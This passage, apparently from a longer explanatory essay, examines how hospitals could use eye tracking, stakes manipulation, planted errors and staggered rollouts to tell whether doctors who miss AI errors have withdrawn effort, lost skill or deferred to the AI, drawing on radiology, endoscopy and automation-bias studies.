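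Asking people where they looked is no substitute for tracking their eyes. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

### Three ways to miss a lesion

The radiologist Harold Kundel and colleagues recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the clinician had looked at them. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a look counted if it fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, and the cutoff between a brief look and a long one was 0.6 seconds.

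The table adds the explanation that each type of miss suggests most readily, along with some others that fit.

| Type of miss | Where the eyes went | Share of misses | Obvious explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never near the nodule | 30% | Effort withdrawal | Lost skill at searching, or a habit of waiting for the AI's cues |
| Recognition error | On the nodule, but only briefly | 25% | Skill loss | Skimming, or attention to something else |
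| Decision error | On the nodule for longer | 45% | Deference | Lost skill at judging what they see, or a stricter criterion |

The clinicians in Kundel's study had no AI to defer to, yet nearly half of their misses were decision errors. So a miss after a long look is not enough to show that a doctor deferred to the AI. The tester has to compare the same doctor with and without the AI. Suppose a doctor working alone misses 20 of 100 planted errors, nine of them after a long look. With the AI, the doctor misses 50 of 100 similar errors, 35 of them after a long look. Of the 30 extra misses, 26 followed a long look, so the doctor is probably not just skipping items.

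A search error can come from reduced effort or lost skill, because knowing where to look is a skill. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that experts' eyes reach abnormalities sooner and with fewer fixations, while novices spend time on conspicuous but irrelevant structures such as the heart. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26 percent of the lung tissue on CT scans, but that part contained 75 percent of the nodules. An out-of-practice radiologist might look at more of the scan and find fewer nodules. Even among experts, endoscopists with different polyp detection rates have different gaze patterns, according to *Visual gaze patterns in trainee endoscopists* (2022).

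The rest of the eye-movement record can help tell reduced effort from lost skill. A doctor who is skimming tends to make few fixations and finish early, while one who has lost the skill of searching may make many fixations in the wrong places.

The 0.6-second boundary is also questionable. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* argues that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single boundary will misclassify some misses. Kundel's percentages are not a general baseline either. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in one kind of virtual colonoscopy, most misses were recognition errors and hardly any were search errors.

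A hospital that tracked doctors' eyes as they reviewed letters would need its own boundaries. To catch a stopped blood thinner, a doctor must look at both the drug in the letter and its entry in the chart, so a long look at only one of them isn't enough. The tester could base the boundaries on how long the same doctors look at each entry when they catch an error.

### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

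In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100.

The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something as suspicious in 14 others that had no cancer.

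| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on cancers the AI missed (median) | 71% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on those cases | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Cancer-free cases correctly cleared despite the AI's marks (median) | 21% | 39% |
| Length of fixations on those cases | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

The researchers' abstract links the shorter fixations to the cancer-free cases, as does Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. AuntMinnie links them to the missed cancers instead.

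On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader went from catching ten to five or six. Readers' eye movements changed far less, with the fixation rate falling by about 6 percent, which means 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. People normally make several fixations a second, so the researchers presumably counted only some of them. AuntMinnie describes the measure as maintained gaze over specific areas of the image.

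Losing even one fixation may have caused a reader to miss a cancer. A reader working alone might have glanced back at a faint shadow and flagged it, but moved on when the AI left it unmarked. Alternatively, readers may have looked at the cancers much as before and changed only their verdict. An average over the whole case cannot separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to compare, between rounds, how many of the missed cancers readers never looked at.

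Hall quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the misses to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Filippo Pesapane, who led the earlier study of manipulated AI advice, goes further. He writes in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". But a 6 percent contraction only weakly explains a 45 percent fall in the catch rate, unless it mostly affected the search of areas with cancer.

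A change in the readers' criterion for flagging may explain more. On the cancer-free cases that the AI had marked, their false-alarm rate fell from 79 to 61 percent, whereas deferring to the marks would have raised it. Readers seem to have become more reluctant to flag anything, which would lower both their detection and false-alarm rates even if they looked at the same places.

If readers' ability to tell the 14 missed cancers from the 14 cancer-free cases had stayed the same, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 79 to 61 percent would also have cut the catch rate from 71 to about 51 percent, which is about 20 points of the 32-point difference. This rough calculation combines medians from two small sets of unusual cases, so it is only suggestive.

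The AI's scores may have made readers less willing to mark an area as suspicious. AuntMinnie shows one cancer-free mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so when the AI displayed scores of 10 and 35, which may have seemed reassuringly low.

Skill loss is unlikely to explain these misses, because the same readers had caught 71 percent of the same cancers six weeks earlier and, as Hall notes, had little experience with AI. A third round without AI would have strengthened this argument by showing whether the catch rate returned to 71 percent. The AI round always came second, so readers may also have been less motivated to judge cases they had already seen, although familiarity should have made the cancers easier to find. Readers who have used AI every day for years could still have lost some skill.

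### Looking less without missing more

In another mammography experiment, radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI and performed better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 women's examinations with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1 percent, but they spent longer looking at the cancers, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

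The radiologists' overall accuracy also rose with AI. The probability that they rated a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case went from 93 to 97 percent. Their catch rate rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent, though this could have been due to chance. Reading time hardly changed. The radiologists had mostly moved their attention to where it was useful, but a tester who measured effort by coverage would have concluded that they had become careless.

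This is compatible with the results of Taib and colleagues. Concentrating on the areas an AI marks helps when the cancer is in one of them but can do harm when it is elsewhere. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases. The same reassurance would be dangerous if the AI had missed a cancer. To measure that danger, researchers need to report coverage separately for cases the AI got wrong.

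Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 colonoscopy videos to 21 people with varying experience, both with and without an AI that detects polyps. With the AI, participants' eyes travelled a shorter distance. They reacted to polyps no faster, even though the AI was faster than they were, and they misinterpreted normal bowel lining more often.

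Troya and colleagues mention deskilling as a possible consequence, but their experiment did not test for it.

Guiding where endoscopists look can help them find more adenomas. The American Gastroenterological Association's report *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial that randomly assigned 400 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the endoscopist received feedback from an eye tracker. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 53.3 percent of patients with the feedback and 39.2 percent without it.

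This suggests that endoscopists could recognise many of the adenomas they would otherwise have missed, once they looked in the right place. A hospital could use such feedback as a test. If a doctor's catch rate recovers when something prompts them to look at neglected areas, they can still recognise errors, but they may have lost skill at searching or been making less effort. Some of the gain may also come from knowing that someone is recording their gaze.

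Feedback on where people looked does not always help much, however. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists did better after seeing which spots had held their gaze, but they also cite experiments in which showing people where they had looked helped little.

### Disengagement and declining vigilance

Reviewers may stop paying attention because little is happening or because they have been working for too long. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two causes by tracking the eyes of 12 volunteers who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes (*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*).

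The volunteers watched four readings that constantly fluctuated slightly: altitude, speed, heading and wing flap position. Whenever the autopilot made a large change, they had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous large change. If it did, the autopilot was right.

The researchers varied disengagement by making people wait between 8 and 92 seconds for the next large change, and studied vigilance by comparing earlier and later parts of the session. They measured eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when there was nothing to react to.

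| Eye measure | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Saccades | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | Fewer and longer | Shorter, with no clear change in number |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More frequent and longer |
| Eyelids | No clear change | Slightly narrower, but this result was uncertain |

The length of fixations and the number of blinks changed in opposite directions. The differences linked to waiting were small. The researchers' estimates imply that people made about 10 percent fewer saccades after the longest wait than after the shortest, and took about a quarter of a second longer to respond. Blinks became roughly 60 percent more frequent from the first part of the session to the last.

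These measures are far too inaccurate to diagnose an individual, so a hospital could not rely on them to identify disengaged doctors. Ficarella and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from people's eye movements whether their next response would be slow or fast. At best, it was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The experiment also provides little evidence about missed errors. People judged 90 percent of the changes correctly, and neither longer waits nor time on the task clearly affected their accuracy. But the researchers excluded the roughly 10 percent of trials in which people gave no response. In some of those trials, people may have failed to notice the change, which is the closest equivalent to a doctor approving a faulty letter.

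The researchers also did not test for skill loss. The volunteers were doing a task designed for the experiment, so they had no long-established skill to lose. A doctor who had lost skill might also stare longer at a difficult entry, and an eye tracker would record fixations much like those of someone whose mind was wandering.

### Looking without seeing

People can inspect the evidence that an aid is wrong and still follow its advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When an alarm went off, the students had to work out what had failed. Each tank level or flow reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could log which readings each student opened.

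Fourteen students worked alone. The other 42 had an automated aid that suggested a diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Of the 14 who worked alone, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every one. A tester who saw only the log would have concluded that these 11 had checked properly and must have either lost the skill or deferred to the aid.

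The time students spent on each reading suggests another explanation, that those who missed the aid's error looked at the readings without taking in what they showed. These students spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid. Skill loss is unlikely, because students who had used the aid diagnosed faults about as accurately without it at the end of the experiment as at the start.

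In an earlier experiment with 88 students, the same researchers looked more closely at what people had noticed. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings, which fits effort withdrawal.
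- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low.
- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, which is clear deference.

The researchers call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". Poor memory alone is unlikely to explain it, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked. But students who had just accepted the aid's answer may have remembered the readings as agreeing with it. The researchers logged mouse clicks instead of eye movements in both experiments, so a student could have opened a reading without looking at it.

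In the checking model, reduced effort resembles lost skill when a reviewer looks at an item without taking it in. The reviewer appears to have checked the item, so the miss lowers the estimate of *s*, the chance of noticing an error in a checked item. A hospital could guard against this by occasionally asking doctors what the chart said about a drug, immediately after they approve a letter with a planted error about it. It should not ask too often, or doctors will start memorising charts to prepare for the questions.

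Experts can also look directly at something and not notice it when no AI is involved. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

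Wu and Wolfe report that these radiologists' eyes rested on the gorilla for an average of 0.329 seconds. If that average includes the eight who never looked directly at it, the other 12 must have looked for about 0.55 seconds on average. Under Kundel's classification, the eight made search errors and the 12 typically made recognition errors. None had lost the ability to recognise a gorilla. They were looking for small white nodules, and the gorilla was large and dark.

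Wu and Wolfe acknowledge that gorillas are a poor model for real findings, since radiologists have no reason to expect one in a lung. But in a later laboratory task, non-experts searching for any member of a broad category, such as animals or hats, missed over 30 percent of the targets. A doctor concentrating on drug doses might similarly look straight at another patient's name in a letter and not notice it.

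*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating every such miss as the same phenomenon. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something visible and unexpected while concentrating on something else. A reviewer looking for AI errors expects some, so inattentional blindness is usually not the cause when they miss one.

Some experiments on inattentional blindness end with a trial in which people only have to look for the object they may have missed. A hospital could adapt this by showing doctors a letter they had wrongly approved, together with the chart, and telling them that the letter contains an error. A doctor who quickly finds the error can still recognise it, whatever the eye tracker recorded the first time. If a doctor searches both documents carefully and still can't find it, the problem is more likely a lack of skill.

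## Combining the tests in one study

No single test can distinguish all three reviewers, A, B and C, in the checking model. Raising the stakes or logging what each doctor opens can't separate B, who has lost skill, from C, who defers to the AI. Switching the AI off may not separate B from A, who skips drafts and may also put little effort into unaided work.

Few studies have combined these tests. In a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after having used it. That was the Polish colonoscopy study, which did not vary the stakes. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on people making decisions with AI. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and few varied the incentives on purpose.

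Random assignment alone doesn't distinguish reduced effort from lost skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent and lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17 percent. But the researchers randomised access to the tutor, not how much of the thinking students did themselves, so the trial doesn't establish why the exam scores fell.

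### The crossed design

A hospital could find out more by crossing two factors, AI on or off and ordinary or high stakes. Every condition uses the task from the unassisted test block, in which the doctor checks a list of drugs against a patient's chart. With the AI on, its recommendation appears next to each drug. The study could run as follows:

1. Before the AI arrives, test every doctor without it, under both ordinary and high stakes. These scores are the baseline.
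2. Choose at random which doctors get the AI. The others form a comparison group that never uses it.
3. Several months later, test the doctors who use the AI in all four conditions, and the comparison group in the two without AI.
4. Use new but equally difficult cases each time, with the same kinds of planted error at the same rate, and vary the order of the conditions between doctors.
5. Record catch rates, false-alarm rates and which chart entries each doctor opens.

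The planted errors are stopped drugs, which the AI recommends anyway when it is on.

Using the same rate of planted errors matters because people search differently when errors are common. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since the first test took place during real work and the second in a laboratory. Either way, a hospital that tested doctors with the AI during normal work and without it in a test session where cancer was common could mistake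 a gap of this size for deference to the AI.

### Three reviewers in four conditions

The table gives invented catch rates for the three reviewers, based on the checking model. Under ordinary stakes, A checks 45 percent of items with the AI on and 70 percent with it off. Under high stakes, A checks 90 percent with the AI on or off. B and C check 90 percent under ordinary stakes and 95 percent under high stakes.

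| Reviewer | Baseline (no AI, high stakes) | AI on, ordinary stakes | AI on, high stakes | AI off, ordinary stakes | AI off, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (withdrawn) | 81% | 40% | 81% | 63% | 81% |
| B (lost skill) | 86% | 40% | 43% | 40% | 43% |
| C (defers) | 86% | 40% | 43% | 81% | 86% |

Three comparisons divide each doctor's decline, in percentage points, between the three causes:

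| Estimate | Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Baseline minus AI off, high stakes | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Effort withdrawal | AI on, high stakes minus AI on, ordinary stakes | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| Deference | AI off, high stakes minus AI on, high stakes | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Total decline | Baseline minus AI on, ordinary stakes | 41 | 46 | 46 |

The three estimates add up to the total decline whatever the data, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Their adding up is therefore not evidence that the labels are right, and each label depends on its own assumptions.

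The lost-skill estimate assumes that the high stakes brought out full effort both at baseline and in the later test. B's log supports this, because B opened 95 percent of the relevant chart entries. If B had opened only half, much of the 43-point drop could be due to reduced effort. The estimate also assumes that B isn't still waiting for the AI's cues. The tester can check this by pointing B to the right line of the chart and seeing whether B recognises the error.

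If the comparison group's high-stakes catch rate fell by 5 points over the same months, the AI probably did not cause about 5 points of B's 43-point drop. The baseline must also include a high-stakes test. If B caught 76 percent of errors under ordinary stakes before the AI arrived, comparing that figure with B's later high-stakes rate of 43 percent would show a loss of only 33 points.

Before attributing A's 41-point rise to effort withdrawal, the tester has to check whether false alarms also rose, since A may just have become more willing to flag drugs. And if high stakes already raised A's catch rate from 76 to 81 percent at baseline, before the AI was introduced, only 36 of the 41 points are new.

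A bonus that is too small makes withdrawal look like deference. Suppose that with the AI on, the bonus raises A's catch rate to only 60 percent, while A still reaches 81 percent with the AI off. The calculation would then give 20 points for withdrawal and 21 for deference, although A never deferred. The mistake would be visible in the log, because A would have opened only about two-thirds of the relevant entries with the AI on.

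The deference estimate assumes that switching the AI off removes only the temptation to agree with it. But doctors who used to glance at a chart entry without taking it in may also read it properly once they have no recommendation to confirm. Asking doctors what the chart said right after a miss can help separate these doctors from those who noticed the error but deferred to the AI. Higher stakes can also increase deference. If C trusted the AI more when the stakes were higher and C's catch rate with the AI on fell from 40 to 30 percent, the withdrawal estimate would be minus 10 points and the deference estimate would be 56.

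None of the three calculations uses the fourth condition, AI off with ordinary stakes. In that condition, A scores 63 percent, 18 points below baseline, so a hospital that had only switched the AI off would probably have concluded that A had lost skill.

Many real reviewers will have more than one problem. The earlier doctor who had both lost skill and cut back on checking caught 20 percent of errors at first and 40 percent when the stakes rose. That gives a withdrawal estimate of 20 points, half of A's, although both doctors doubled their checking. The ratio of the two catch rates is a better measure because it is the same for both doctors, but it is unreliable when a doctor catches only a few errors.

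If 5 percent of lists contain a planted error, giving a doctor 100 errors in each of the four conditions would require 8,000 lists, or 320 working days at 25 lists a day. Even then, the tester would know that doctor's d′ only roughly. A more practical study would give each of 25 doctors 20 planted errors per condition, which takes 64 working days, and draw conclusions about the group.

### Sudden jumps and slow climbs

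The tester can also plot the catch rate across the unaided, high-stakes block. A doctor who has been withholding effort can do better from the first case, while one who has lost skill should start low and improve slowly with practice.

A fast climb is harder to interpret, because people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, measured this in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give the formula:

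savings = (L − R) / L

where L is the time needed to learn the list at first and R is the time needed to relearn it. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 1 if no relearning is necessary. After a day, Ebbinghaus's savings were 0.337, so relearning took about a third less time. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, found similar results with one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists after intervals of 20 minutes to 31 days.

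Murre and Chessa prove that savings equal the share of the original memory that survives, provided memory strength grows at a constant rate during learning. If the same were true of checking drug lists, a doctor who first needed 200 cases to become competent and has since lost a quarter of the skill would need only 50 to recover. In a block of several hundred cases, such a quick recovery could easily look like renewed effort.

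An experiment on surgical stitching shows how fast recovery can be. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course. The students put 12 tiny stitches in a silicone tube. Their median time had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and their median number of errors from 42 to 56. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its earlier level, but their quality scores recovered only partly.

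These students had hardly practised for a year, so their quick recovery is not evidence that they had been holding back. Some of the recovery may not have been relearning, though. The students had warmed up with six stitches before the original tests but not before the first retest, which Schildt and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the decline. A hospital should therefore let doctors try a few practice cases before it starts scoring, and should look at accuracy as well as speed.

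The speed of relearning isn't a reliable guide to what people have retained, either. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* found that people adapted their movements faster the second time, but the longer-lasting part of the adaptation did not benefit. *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation* describes a kind of unconscious movement correction that people relearn more slowly than they first learned it. Checking a chart is very different from correcting a movement, but these findings are a reason not to judge whether a doctor has lost skill or reduced effort from the speed of recovery alone.

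Lowering the stakes again would make the curve more informative. If the doctor's catch rate falls back once the bonus ends, the improvement came mostly from effort. If it stays high, the doctor has probably relearned the skill or dropped a habit picked up from the AI.

Taking the test is also practice, so a long test block partly reverses the loss it is supposed to measure. If a doctor who used to score 86 percent starts the block at 43 and climbs steadily to 75, the average is 59, which understates the 43-point loss by more than a third. The first few dozen cases best show what the doctor could do on arrival, though so few cases give only a rough estimate. Withholding feedback until the end slows the relearning.

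People get better at a task just by repeating it, as those without AI did in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. A doctor whose score hasn't changed since the baseline may therefore have fallen behind the comparison group.

### Gan and Gan's staggered rollout

Some hospitals will not want to permanently deny the AI to a group of doctors. Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge design, in which teams get a checking tool in random order until every team has it. Researchers test expertise before the rollout, record how much people practise and how much they rely on the tool, and periodically test them without it. Until the last team gets the tool, some teams have used it for longer than others and some have not used it at all.

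Such a rollout would have avoided several of the problems with the Polish study. If patients change or a screening programme closes, this affects teams with and without the tool alike, so researchers can separate these changes from the tool's effect. Because teams get the tool in random order, researchers can also attribute a fall in doctors' unaided scores to the tool. However, the design cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, although Gan and Gan write that it can. If using the tool makes doctors try less even when it is off, their unaided scores will fall after their team gets it, just as they would if the doctors had lost skill.

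Gan and Gan also suggest randomly assigning some people to extra training, to see whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. If it does, lost skill becomes a more plausible explanation. But a course on drug errors might also lead doctors to check more by reminding them that the AI makes mistakes. Raising the stakes in some of the unaided tests would help distinguish these effects. Training that restores skill should raise scores on the high-stakes tests, while training that only motivates people should mainly raise scores on the ordinary tests.

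Researchers analyzing a staggered rollout usually assume that the treatment has its full effect at once, which can mislead them here because skill loss should grow with time. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that in that case the usual estimate is a weighted sum of the effects after each length of exposure, and that some of the weights can be negative.

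Suppose four groups of teams get the AI one quarter apart, and the catch rate falls by 0, 2, 10 and 20 points after one, two, three and four quarters of use. The average loss is 8 points. With a plausible degree of similarity within teams, the formula from Kenny and colleagues gives weights of 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15. The estimated loss is

0.90 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.9

The hospital would conclude that the AI had *improved* unaided performance by about 3 points. To avoid this, researchers can estimate a separate effect for each length of exposure.

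They also have to decide whether the effect depends on how long a team has used the AI or on the date, as it might if a software update reached every team in the same month. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, warns that confusing the two can also reverse the sign of the result. Adding a second treatment such as training doesn't remove the problem. In simulations, *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) found that wrongly assuming immediate effects could reverse the sign of a treatment's own effect and exaggerate how much two treatments reinforce each other.

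### Decisions before the data arrive

Before the study starts, the hospital should decide how large a decline would matter. For colonoscopy, the evidence for making this decision is unusually good. According to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a large study linked each extra percentage point in an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate to a 3 percent lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* reports that the same relation held in a later period, when detection rates were higher. If the link is causal, a 6-point fall like the one in Poland would raise the risk by about 20 percent, and even a 2-point fall would raise it by about 6 percent.

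For discharge letters, the hospital could choose the smallest change worth acting on by estimating how many more errors would reach patients. If it sends 50,000 letters a year and 2 percent of the drafts contain an error, a 10-point fall in the catch rate lets through another 100 errors a year. The hospital might decide that this is enough to act on and choose 10 points.

The study should then use that figure to interpret small differences. Researchers often treat "no significant recovery" after a bonus as evidence of lost skill, but a study with few doctors or few errors can easily miss a real recovery. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

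An equivalence test shows whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. For the hospital, the researchers would calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the recovery and check whether it lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. An interval from −2 to 8 would mean any recovery was too small to matter, while one from −8 to 14 would be inconclusive. Researchers who only want to rule out a meaningful improvement can test the upper limit alone.

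The same reasoning applies to a claim that doctors have kept their skill. The hospital has to rule out a 10-point decline from the baseline, not just fail to find a statistically significant one.

The number of doctors needed depends on the limit. If each doctor sees 20 planted errors per condition and catches about 40 percent, the difference between a doctor's scores in two conditions would have a standard deviation of about 15 points from chance alone. By Lakens's formula, a study would then need about 20 doctors for an 80 percent chance of ruling out changes of 10 points in either direction, assuming there is no real change. With a limit of 5 points, it would need nearly 80. Differences between doctors would increase both numbers.

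Even if performance clearly doesn't recover, that doesn't prove lost skill, because the bonus may have been too small to restore full effort. The hospital should therefore also decide in advance what would count as evidence of full effort, such as opening at least 90 percent of the relevant chart entries. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide whether the bonus was large enough based on whether it likes the result.

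### Protecting patients and reviewers

Planting errors in live work means deceiving reviewers, at least briefly, and can put other people at risk. Evans and colleagues limited both problems. An ethics board approved their study, and the radiologists gave written consent beforehand without knowing which cases were planted. The researchers replaced the patients' identifying details with fictitious ones and kept the planted cases out of official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned then that it was part of the study. No one reported recognising a planted case before that.

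Researchers at the University of Minnesota showed what can go wrong without such an agreement. In August 2020, they submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux operating system to see whether its reviewers would catch them. They used false identities, according to the Linux Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, posted by Cook (2021). In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university apologised for the "ill-conceived" study and said that the changes had never got past review. The board still had to re-examine 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

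Switching off a useful AI can harm patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial of 105,915 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. If the same difference applied elsewhere, returning to standard reading for 10,000 women would miss about 14 cancers that AI-supported reading would have found. A test block in which one radiologist reads without AI could miss even more.

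The safest solution is to run the unaided blocks on recorded cases that have already been diagnosed. If the hospital needs to test live work, the doctor can record a decision, then see the AI's answer before anyone acts on that decision. This protects the patient, but it isn't quite the same as switching the AI off, because a doctor who knows they will see the AI's answer afterwards may try less hard.

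If managers can use the scores to discipline doctors, doctors may refuse to take part or may prepare specially for the test. The hospital can promise to keep individual scores confidential, and explain beforehand that it will make an exception if a doctor is missing so many errors that patients are in danger. Someone then has to step in before the study ends, even if that spoils the data.
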